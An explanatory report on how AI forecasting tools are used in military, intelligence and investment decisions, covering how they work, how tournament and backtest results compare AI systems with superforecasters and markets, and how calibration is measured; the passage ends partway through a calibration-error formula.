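# AI forecasting tools in military, intelligence and investment decisions: reliability, human reliance and responsibility

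## What AI forecasting tools are and who uses them

An AI forecasting tool is a computer system that outputs a probability or predicted value for something not yet known, such as whether a government will fall, how many people a war will displace or what a share will cost next month. Some are statistical models of a kind researchers have built for decades. Others are recent and use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text. LLMs can read news and data, reason in words and state a probability. Foreign ministries, UN agencies and investment firms consult forecasting tools, and at least two defence ministries are testing or preparing one.

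RAND, an American think tank that runs research centres for the US Department of Defense, has a new AI forecasting system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF). For *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, published in May 2026 during an uneasy truce between America and Iran, The Economist asked RAND to try ISF on the prospects of a popular uprising in Iran. ISF gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or give way to another by the end of 2026, which is higher than many experts would give. ISF had no classified intelligence, and no human had vetted its inputs or outputs. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, says government agencies that commission forecasts usually get such vetting. He still calls ISF "the better crystal ball".

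It is unclear how much of the 20% came from a machine. The Economist calls ISF an AI forecasting system. RAND calls it a "hybrid methodology" on its website page, which says it combines probability forecasts with older techniques such as scenario writing and does not mention AI. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) sets out five steps for a team of project managers, subject experts, forecasters and officials. The team agrees on the issue, writes scenarios and breaks them down into questions with a definite answer, maps those questions, updates the scenarios with the forecasters' probabilities as events unfold, and briefs policymakers before starting again. Presumably RAND automated some or all of this for the magazine's run, but neither description confirms it.

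### What a probability forecast is and how to score one

The Iran figure is a probability forecast: a number between 0 and 1 attached to an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write it as

$$\hat{\pi} = \hat{P}(Z = 1 \mid I_t)$$

Here Z is 1 if the event happens by the deadline and 0 if it does not, and I_t is the information available strictly before time t, when the forecaster has to answer. The rule for deciding whether the event happened deserves more attention than it usually gets, because two people could agree on everything they expect to happen in Tehran and still state different probabilities if they read the question differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a palace coup that left Iran's constitution in place would count as a replacement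 of the regime.

A forecaster normally starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. The base rate is easy to find for large takeovers of listed companies. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,648 of them from 2022 to 2025, and 84% closed as announced. Finding a base rate for the fall of the Iranian regime is hard, because it depends on whether the forecaster looks at all autocracies, autocracies after a war, or Iran's own past.

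The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Suppose an analyst gives 20% to a coup that does not happen, 70% to a rate cut that does, and 90% to a ceasefire that does not. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their average is 0.31. Answering 50% all three times would have scored 0.25. The analyst leaned the right way twice but still scored worse than that, because squaring gives a confident miss much more weight.

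A Brier score is only meaningful when compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions, or with the score from always forecasting the base rate. With the takeover figures above, a person who knew nothing about any deal and said 84% every time would score about 0.13, which looks good. Judging a forecaster also takes many questions. If the Iranian regime survives 2026, the 20% forecast will score 0.04, and if it falls, 0.64, but neither result would show whether 20% was the right forecast.

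Developers most like to compare their tools with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters are rare, and Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) point out in *AIA Forecaster* that skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. The best AI systems now perform at about the level of superforecasters in some contests, a result that the next section examines.

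### Statistical conflict models

The first family of tools learns from records of past violence, which people compile by hand. ACLED, a non-profit in Wisconsin, pays about 150 researchers around the world to track riots, government crackdowns, gang warfare and military attacks. A modeller can turn such records into a table with one row for each region and month. ACLED's own model, CAST, adds indicators such as infant mortality and whether peace talks have taken place. Models of this type search the old rows for patterns that came before violence, then look for the same patterns in the newest rows. CAST forecasts up to six months ahead and can predict the number of events instead of a probability. For July 2023 it predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará, and all three numbers were correct.

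That forecast was impressive, but it is only one success, and criminal factions had already been fighting in Ceará. ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. This explains why the models work and why they are less successful at predicting new wars.

Håvard Hegre leads VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, at the Peace Research Institute Oslo. He stresses conditions that amplify a risk. Nearby oil or diamonds raise the odds of conflict because successful rebels can expect to get rich. Heatwaves have a long-established link with riots.

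A related set of models at the International Organisation for Migration (IOM), a UN body, predicts how many people conflict and natural disasters will displace. Its first forecast after an upgrade, published on 1 April 2026, was that drought, floods and fighting would displace 304,362 people in Somalia within three months. The last three digits of that figure are of no practical use. On 20 April an IOM data scientist thought the figure might be only a few percent off, though less than a quarter of the period had passed.

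### Systems built on language models

A language-model forecasting system starts with a question in ordinary words. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on how to weigh the evidence such systems collect, lists their usual methods: splitting up the question, searching for information, combining several forecasts and correcting the result.

Some forecasting systems start by splitting a question into subquestions. For example, when RAND's human forecasters are asked whether Russia will invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027, they first ask how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces once the fighting in Ukraine ends. Language models can also write subquestions of this kind, and *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes an experiment with them.

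The software then searches for information using one or more agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a search engine and use the results to decide what to do next. Mantic, a London start-up, describes its version in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. For the question "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" its agents look for news of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and the condition of the Venezuelan economy. A second model receives a summary of the findings in its prompt and makes the forecast.

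Mantic has that second model describe several scenarios, each with a weight and a spread of dates on which the event might occur. The software then computes the probability from those, instead of having the model state a number directly. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.2 to an escalation, with a 60% chance of an attack before the deadline, and 0.8 to a stand-off, with a 5% chance. The forecast is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, or 16%.

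An AI forecasting system can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs. Alur and colleagues, who built the AIA Forecaster at the hedge fund Bridgewater, attribute this to runs that miss a key fact, runs that stick to a wrong base rate, and randomness. The remedy is to run the system several times and combine the answers. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) rebuilt two such systems from their published descriptions. Its version of Bridgewater's system uses ten agents that search for information, and its version of a system from the AI company xAI averages eight forecasts without further adjustment.

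A plain average of the individual forecasts is hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read the forecasts and settle on a final one, the result was much less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results with a supervising agent that has a narrower job. It looks for points on which the forecasts disagree and runs new searches to resolve them, often by looking up a base rate or checking a claimed fact.

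The final step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. A model may answer 60%, for example, when the true probability is about 85%. Their system therefore pushes forecasts away from 50% with Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another. In the simplest case, it only multiplies. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, so 60% (3 to 2) becomes 69% (9 to 4), and 10% (1 to 9) becomes about 1.2% (1 to 81). If a model were already too confident, this correction would make its forecasts worse.

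Some developers also train the forecasting model. Mantic took an openly available model, gave it around 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date, and used the Brier score of each answer as the reward. The outcomes were already known, but they came after the model's training data ended.

To a user, these tools look like a slow and rather expensive chatbot. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is reassuring,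 but the forecasters may share the same evidence and blind spots, and nobody can check the answer until 2040.

### Models of prices and returns

In finance the unknown is often a number, so the forecast is a range of future values with a probability for each. Classic tools use the past values of the series being forecast. An ARIMA model, for example, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values or changes and its own recent errors. Newer methods such as boosted trees add up many small decision rules, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. All these tools can use news only if someone first turns it into numbers. Language models can read the text directly, but Xu and colleagues find no proof that they extrapolate numerical series better than specialised models do. In one experiment they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged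 or improved it.

A good forecast is also not yet a profitable one, because the market price already contains a forecast. Merger arbitrage, the business of betting on whether announced takeovers will close, shows this well. Jajal and colleagues recover the market's probability of a good outcome for shareholders from three prices:

$$p = \frac{S - S^-}{S^+ - S^-}$$

S is today's share price, S⁺ is what the share will be worth if the deal succeeds, and S⁻ is what it will be worth if the deal fails. Suppose a share trades at $48 after a cash offer of $50, and would fall to $40 without the deal. Ignoring interest, the price implies an 80% chance that the deal will close. An investor who puts the chance at 90% values the share at $49 and should buy. One who puts it at 70% values the share at $47 and should stay away, even though both expect the deal to close. Investors make money from the difference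 between their probability and the market's, provided that theirs is right.

Jajal and colleagues built a system that uses language models to forecast the outcomes of announced mergers. Twelve research agents each study one aspect of a deal, drawing on merger agreements, regulatory filings and shareholder registers. Another model, trained on past deals with explanations written in hindsight, then divides the probability among three outcomes: the deal closes as announced, a higher bid appears, or the deal fails without a higher bid.

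### Who uses the tools

The statistical conflict models have the best-documented users. According to The Economist, UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, while the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS. Hegre has also trained NATO officials on VIEWS. Corrado Scognamillo of UNDP's crisis-risk unit says his team finds only three publicly available models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once conflict has begun. The article gives no examples of decisions these bodies based on a forecast.

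The evidence of military use is mostly of plans and trials. The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is building a "prediction hub" for Germany's defence ministry. Its work will include analysing images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras for clues such as how protesters gather, hold their ground and disperse. Aldebaran Threat Consultants, an intelligence firm in Dubai, compiles databases that some of its defence-ministry clients plan to feed into their own forecasting models. KP.UA's *ШІ прогнозуватиме дії ворога* ("AI will predict the enemy's actions") reports that Ukraine's defence ministry is testing SPECTR, a platform that analyses data from the front and predicts what the enemy will do.

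It is harder to tell whether intelligence agencies use AI forecasts. RAND offers its forecasting services to the US intelligence community and to military commands, and Vassalo's remark about customary vetting implies that agencies do commission forecasts. RAND's public platform, on which several thousand people submitted forecasts from 2024, has closed. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, urges the US and Britain to start a joint project and to fix the agencies' data problems first. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends forecasting as a supplement to the methods analysts already use. Both papers are proposals, and neither is evidence that an agency relies on an AI forecast today. Agencies may do so without public evidence, because they use AI almost entirely in secret,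 which Privacy International criticises in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. That investigation concludes that the agencies' tools can likely predict people's movements, among other things.

Sellers make larger claims. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), an investor on Mantic's board says that some companies and government agencies have already integrated its AI. Mantic declined to name its customers. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the company has worked for the British government, but it quotes no official and doesn't describe the work. The report is plausible, but no department has confirmed it. Another firm, Redpoint Advisors, launched a tool called Rift in late October 2026 to assess the risk of conflict and protest in a country, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive : Redpoint Advisors s'aventure dans l'anticipation des conflits*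 (2026). The launch shows that the firm expects demand, but it isn't evidence that any government has bought the tool.

Evidence of actual use is stronger in finance, though it also comes from people with an interest in the tools. Jajal and colleagues deploy their merger system to support analysts and portfolio managers, so a person still decides whether to trade on its forecasts. Bridgewater's researchers built and published the AIA Forecaster, but that alone does not show that the fund trades on it. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane told Hürriyet Daily News that customers already use its forecasts when making trading decisions, and Preseen's Veniamin Veselovsky said hedge funds were the quickest to buy.

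Bettors on prediction markets also use AI forecasting tools. On these websites, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Preseen's other founder, Theo Summer, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on one such site, Kalshi. FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Astral Codex Ten, which repeats the claim and believes it, concedes that it could be luck. Stories like these reach the public because the bets paid off, and people who lost money with similar software have little reason to publicize it. Summer did not expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy money and competitors with similar systems were starting to go after the rest.

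## What accuracy tests show and leave untested

Forecasting tournaments are better evidence of accuracy than stories about winning traders, because the organisers set the questions in advance and score everyone who enters. In 2026 the best AI systems about matched the best human forecasters in these tournaments. But nearly all the questions had a short deadline and a clear answer, and many came with a market price that the systems could copy.

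### The 2026 results

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, asks AI systems for the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the outcomes in its training data, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which software writes from templates and data series such as ACLED's conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Entrants may use search tools, extra training and combinations of models.

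FRI found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. This means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes the case for parity somewhat weaker for those systems.

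Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. FRI considers this the more telling result. Language models are good at looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which helps them on dataset questions, but market questions often require judgment about a new situation.

Two months later, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. According to Hindustan Times, hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and earned points for how close their forecasts were to the right answer and how long they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

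An AI had won the Cup for the first time, but its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and luck affects who wins a single season. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition matches.

Metaculus runs a stricter contest, FutureEval, in which bots and ten of its Pro Forecasters answer the same questions. The spring 2026 season had 99 shared questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It then combined the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team, did the same for the Pros, and compared the two. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for each season so far. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

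| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots had made no visible progress for a year and then nearly caught up with the Pros. Metaculus uses the Pros as its benchmark for the best human forecasters, so weak opponents are unlikely to explain the bots' gains.

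The results for individuals favour humans a little more. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. A buyer usually gets one system, and the best individual bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

### The human baseline

Within weeks of FRI's announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI had compared constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that reanalyses FRI's public data, 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had an outcome. The two sets count equally towards the overall score, so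 half of the human score depends on the 57 market questions.

The AI systems in the 2026 rankings answered different questions from the humans, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so that nobody gains from getting easier questions. This works only if a forecaster's lead over the market would be about the same on another set of questions. To check one way this could fail, Dominus reweighted the humans' questions to match the mix of near-certain and uncertain questions in the whole pool. The superforecasters' lead over the market barely changed, rising from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

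No adjustment can show how well superforecasters would do today, with much better AI research assistants than they had in 2024. FRI concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. FutureEval doesn't have this problem, because its Pros make new forecasts each season, and its results also suggest near-parity. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's reports that the Pros lead "by a large margin", but those reports cover seasons only up to mid-2025.

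Good Judgment's other complaint is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its clients get forecasts from people who argue with each other and revise, and it cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. This is a fair objection for anyone choosing between an AI system and a superforecasting team. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the institute compares one AI system with the median of a crowd. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member, so the superforecasters had some of the benefit of a team, though not the discussion.

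### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can do quite well by repeating that price. FRI reported earlier that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and Good Judgment complains that the July announcement ignored this. The superforecasters also had the prices, and Dominus quotes one who thought the market's 36% was about right.

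What matters, then, is how much a forecaster adds to the price. ForecastBench's published scores make this hard to see. Since March 2026 they have used the Brier Index, a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. For market questions, the formula is

$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{d + C}\right)$$

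Here d is the forecaster's average squared error minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average squared error over the whole pool. For the superforecasters d is −0.0173, and in August 2026 C was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596 and its square root is 0.244, which gives the superforecasters an index of 75.6. Cassi's system scored 76.6. By Dominus's calculation, a forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would have scored 70.9.

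Index scores from different dates are not comparable because C changes as more questions resolve. In April the superforecasters scored 80.3 and the nearest AI scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen 4.7 points, even though their forecasts had not changed, because the question pool had become harder.

Dominus then tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions had beaten the market. The test resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to measure how much its average lead or deficit varied. With 527 tests, a few entries would seem to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

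ForecastBench's scoring uses the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. Dominus is therefore a little unfair in describing these 442 as losing to the price they were given. In a simpler count against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard still did no better than they would have done by copying it.

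Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Both beat it when tested alone without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because others had singled them out beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system. FRI singled that system out because it scored well on the same leaderboard, and the correction is meant to offset this kind of after-the-fact selection.

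The analysis has not been peer reviewed, but its data and code are public. Dominus acknowledges that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a system might arrive at the same number independently.

An investor can't trade on a forecast that only reproduces the market price, and many of a defence ministry's questions have no market. FRI ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, they scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%. These models lack the tools of the leading entrants, so the score of Cassi's system would probably fall less without the price. How much less is unknown, and this matters a great deal for forecasts about a secret weapons programme or an obscure border dispute.

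### The test on Federal Reserve decisions

Interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a good test of whether forecasters can beat the market, because so many people bet on them. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of Fed decisions since November 2024 from an AI system, the market and superforecasters, and the superforecasters won. This account comes from Good Judgment, which supplied the superforecasters and has a commercial reason to emphasise their success.

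The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning suggests that this is because it drew on market expectations. For the April 2026 meeting it relied heavily on trackers of those expectations, and a week before the September 2025 meeting it started from the CME FedWatch Tool and Polymarket. Good Judgment argues that such a system's forecasts will move whenever the market moves, even when the market overreacts. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the same AI without the trackers, and Good Judgment reports no such run.

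Fortune (2026) describes a study in which the prediction market Kalshi correctly predicted every Fed decision over the period examined. Other forecasters missed only once, in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a percentage point, so Kalshi's advantage over them comes largely from one meeting.

The evidence that human forecasters do better also comes from few events. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. The Fed normally holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the finding covers about 16 decisions. In September 2025 the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. If the market was at 92%, its squared error was 0.0064, compared with zero for the superforecasters. Had the Fed held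 rates, the superforecasters' error would have been 1 and the market's about 0.85. Forecasting 100% therefore improved their score very little on that meeting, and a trader who had bet borrowed money on that certainty could have been ruined if the Fed had held rates.

### Leaks in backtests

The Fed test was a backtest, in which the AI forecast decisions that had already been made. Developers like backtests because they give results immediately. Hindustan Times points out that a company can also wipe its bot's memory, change the instructions and run the same questions again, which no human forecaster can do.

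A test on past events can overstate a model's forecasting ability if the outcome appears in its training data or if a search returns an article from after the supposed date of the forecast. Good Judgment says that the Financial Times controlled for the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

Klement on Investing's *AI can't even forecast inflation* describes a test in which Huiyi Li of the San Francisco Fed and her collaborators asked ChatGPT to forecast past US inflation and compared its forecasts with those of a Cleveland Fed model. They could limit the data they gave ChatGPT to what was available in, say, January 2021, but its training text ran to April 2023 or April 2024, depending on the version, and so already included the actual inflation figures for earlier months. Only the forecasts for May 2024 onwards tested whether it could predict inflation figures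 that were not in its training text.

ChatGPT was less accurate than the Cleveland model in every period. Its error was more than twice as large up to April 2023, more than twelve times as large in the following year, when the researchers could not be sure what its training data included, and more than seven times as large in the clean period. The cutoff date matters because the training data may have included the inflation figures for the first period. But the ratios don't show whether this helped ChatGPT, or by how much, since inflation was much calmer later and the Cleveland model's error was then tiny, which raises the ratio. The newsletter's conclusion that ChatGPT is useless for economics goes too far, especially as the versions tested are now old.

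Even a small leak can change a ranking. Suppose a system would have a Brier score of 0.12 on 100 past questions without leaks, but the answers to five leak and it predicts those perfectly. If the five were of average difficulty, its score improves to 0.114. That 0.006 improvement is larger than the 0.0047 gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. A client who sees only a vendor's backtest should ask how the vendor kept later information out, and whether the system has also forecast events whose outcomes were not yet known.

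### What decision makers ask

Tournament questions need an outcome that everyone can check within a few months, which favours topics with regularly published data. Good Judgment found that ForecastBench's market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, meaning that traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. Good Judgment also reported that, as of April 2026, the questions with known outcomes were skewed towards the shortest deadlines.

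Public information is plentiful in most forecasting tournaments, and AI tools are good at finding it. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in Ethiopian PDFs for one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. An intelligence analyst may instead face a question on which the important facts are secret, missing or deliberately false, and a good tournament score is no evidence that a tool can handle that.

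Decision makers also need more than a probability. A minister who hears that there is a 30% chance of a blockade will want to know why it might happen, what would raise or lower the risk, and what her government could do. Telling the Future makes this point and suggests that AI could help, since it can work through many alternatives quickly and cheaply. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs upwards of $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But the tournaments above hardly test the kinds of forecast needed to explore alternatives.

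### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

Suppose a government is deciding whether to send warships to escort merchant vessels through a strait. A plain forecast gives the probability of an attack on shipping in the next three months. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an attack if the escorts sail, and another if they stay in port. A causal forecast estimates how much sending the escorts would change the risk. The government needs the causal forecast, because the conditional probability of an attack can be higher with escorts even when sending them would reduce the risk.

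In this invented example, every probability is correct. The navy usually sends escorts when the threat is high, and escorts reduce the risk whether the threat is high or low.

| Threat | Chance of this threat | Chance that escorts sail | Attack if they sail | Attack if they stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Low | 70% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The plain forecast is an attack with a probability of about 23%. Escorts sail in 31% of cases, and most of those are cases of high threat. The conditional forecast is therefore about 40% if they sail and 15% if they stay. A minister who read this as advice would keep the ships at home. To find the effect of the decision itself, the forecaster has to hold the mix of threats fixed:

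$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{send escorts}) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(\text{attack} \mid \text{escorts}, t)$$

The left side is the risk if the government sends escorts whatever the threat, and t is the threat level. That risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%. Keeping the ships in port gives a risk of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 28%. Sending escorts therefore cuts the risk by about a third, even though attacks are more common when escorts sail.

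The evidence on how well AI makes conditional forecasts is limited and second-hand. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI tested this about a year earlier and found the AI systems of the time significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted thought that current systems were still worse than top superforecasters, and FRI was preparing a better test. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because a 40% forecast that depends on the escorts sailing can't be checked if they never sail.

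Astral Codex Ten found no studies of causal forecasts. It reports that the same experts suggest adding variables to the conditional forecast until the decision is the only thing that differs. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company is trying something like this. The method works only if the variables include whatever drives the decision. In the strait example, that is the threat level, which the navy may know from secret intelligence that the forecasting tool lacks.

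FRI is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one move and see what happens. They can then compare the forecast with the true answer, which is impossible for real events because history cannot be replayed. It is still unclear whether an AI that understands cause and effect in a game with fixed rules can also predict the effects of decisions involving a real navy and a real adversary.

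### Forecasts over several years

The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and humans find forecasting much harder the further ahead they look. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Both periods are shorter than those in defence planning and long-term investment, which depend on what happens years from now.

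The superforecasters' advantage may shrink over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with outcomes by mid-2025. If that holds more widely, matching superforecasters on short-term questions is weak evidence that an AI system would beat a defence ministry's own specialists over three years.

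AI systems have no comparable record because good ones have not existed long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, according to Hindustan Times. This is only his opinion, but the admission carries some weight because his company sells AI forecasts.

Forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction, as they have been about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts reply that these underestimates reflect a single large error that affects many related questions. Others suspect the forecasting method, because starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly works badly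 when the past is a poor guide. A defence ministry would have the same trouble with a new kind of weapon or a sudden change of alliances.

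## Calibration and overconfidence

An AI tool can do well in a tournament and still assign a 90% probability to events that happen only 70% of the time. This is a serious fault for a ministry or fund that uses the probability to decide whether to act or how much to bet.

### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p the forecaster states,

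$$P(Z = 1 \mid \hat{\pi} = p) = p$$

Here π̂ is the forecast and Z is 1 if the event happens. When such a forecaster gives events a 70% chance, 70% of them happen.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose ten out of 100 countries will have a coup this year. Anna gives every country a 10% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which embassy to evacuate. Ben gives 40% to the ten countries that will have a coup and 30% to the other 90. He is badly calibrated, because everything he puts at 40% happens and nothing he puts at 30% does. But he separates the two groups perfectly. The ability to separate them is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Ben's AUC is 1, and Anna's is 0.5, the same as guessing.

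The Brier score measures accuracy, which depends on both qualities. Lower scores are better, so Anna, at 0.09, looks more accurate than Ben, at 0.117. But Ben's forecasts are more useful, because anyone who knows his record can read 40% as yes and 30% as no. A statistical correction can fix poor calibration, but it can't separate cases that the forecasts don't already distinguish.

A formula published by Allan Murphy in 1973 splits the Brier score into three parts:

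$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much observed frequencies in different groups of forecasts differ from the overall base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate.

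Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied this formula to one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models on about 1,500 Polymarket questions. Reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. Perfect foresight would have raised resolution to 0.215, so the model's main weakness was that it could barely tell likely events from unlikely ones. The researchers gave it no news or search tool, which probably explains much of this weakness.

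### Computing the calibration error

To check calibration, an analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, did this for five language models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The outcomes all came after 1 October 2025, when the newest model's training data ended. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, with Nel's ten groups merged into five.

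| Forecast range | Questions | Average forecast | Share that happened | Events the forecasts imply | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10.0% | 19.1% | 6.8 | 13 |
| 20–40% | 73 | 29.5% | 34.2% | 21.5 | 25 |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50.1% | 34.3% | 35.0 | 24 |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69.1% | 64.2% | 36.6 | 34 |
| 80–100% | 36 | 90.5% | 69.4% | 32.6 | 25 |

A reliability diagram plots the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Claude's leftmost point lies above the diagonal, because events it forecast at about 10% happened nearly twice as often as that, and its rightmost point lies well below the diagonal. This pattern is typical of overconfidence.

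Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of questions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{o}_b \rvert$$

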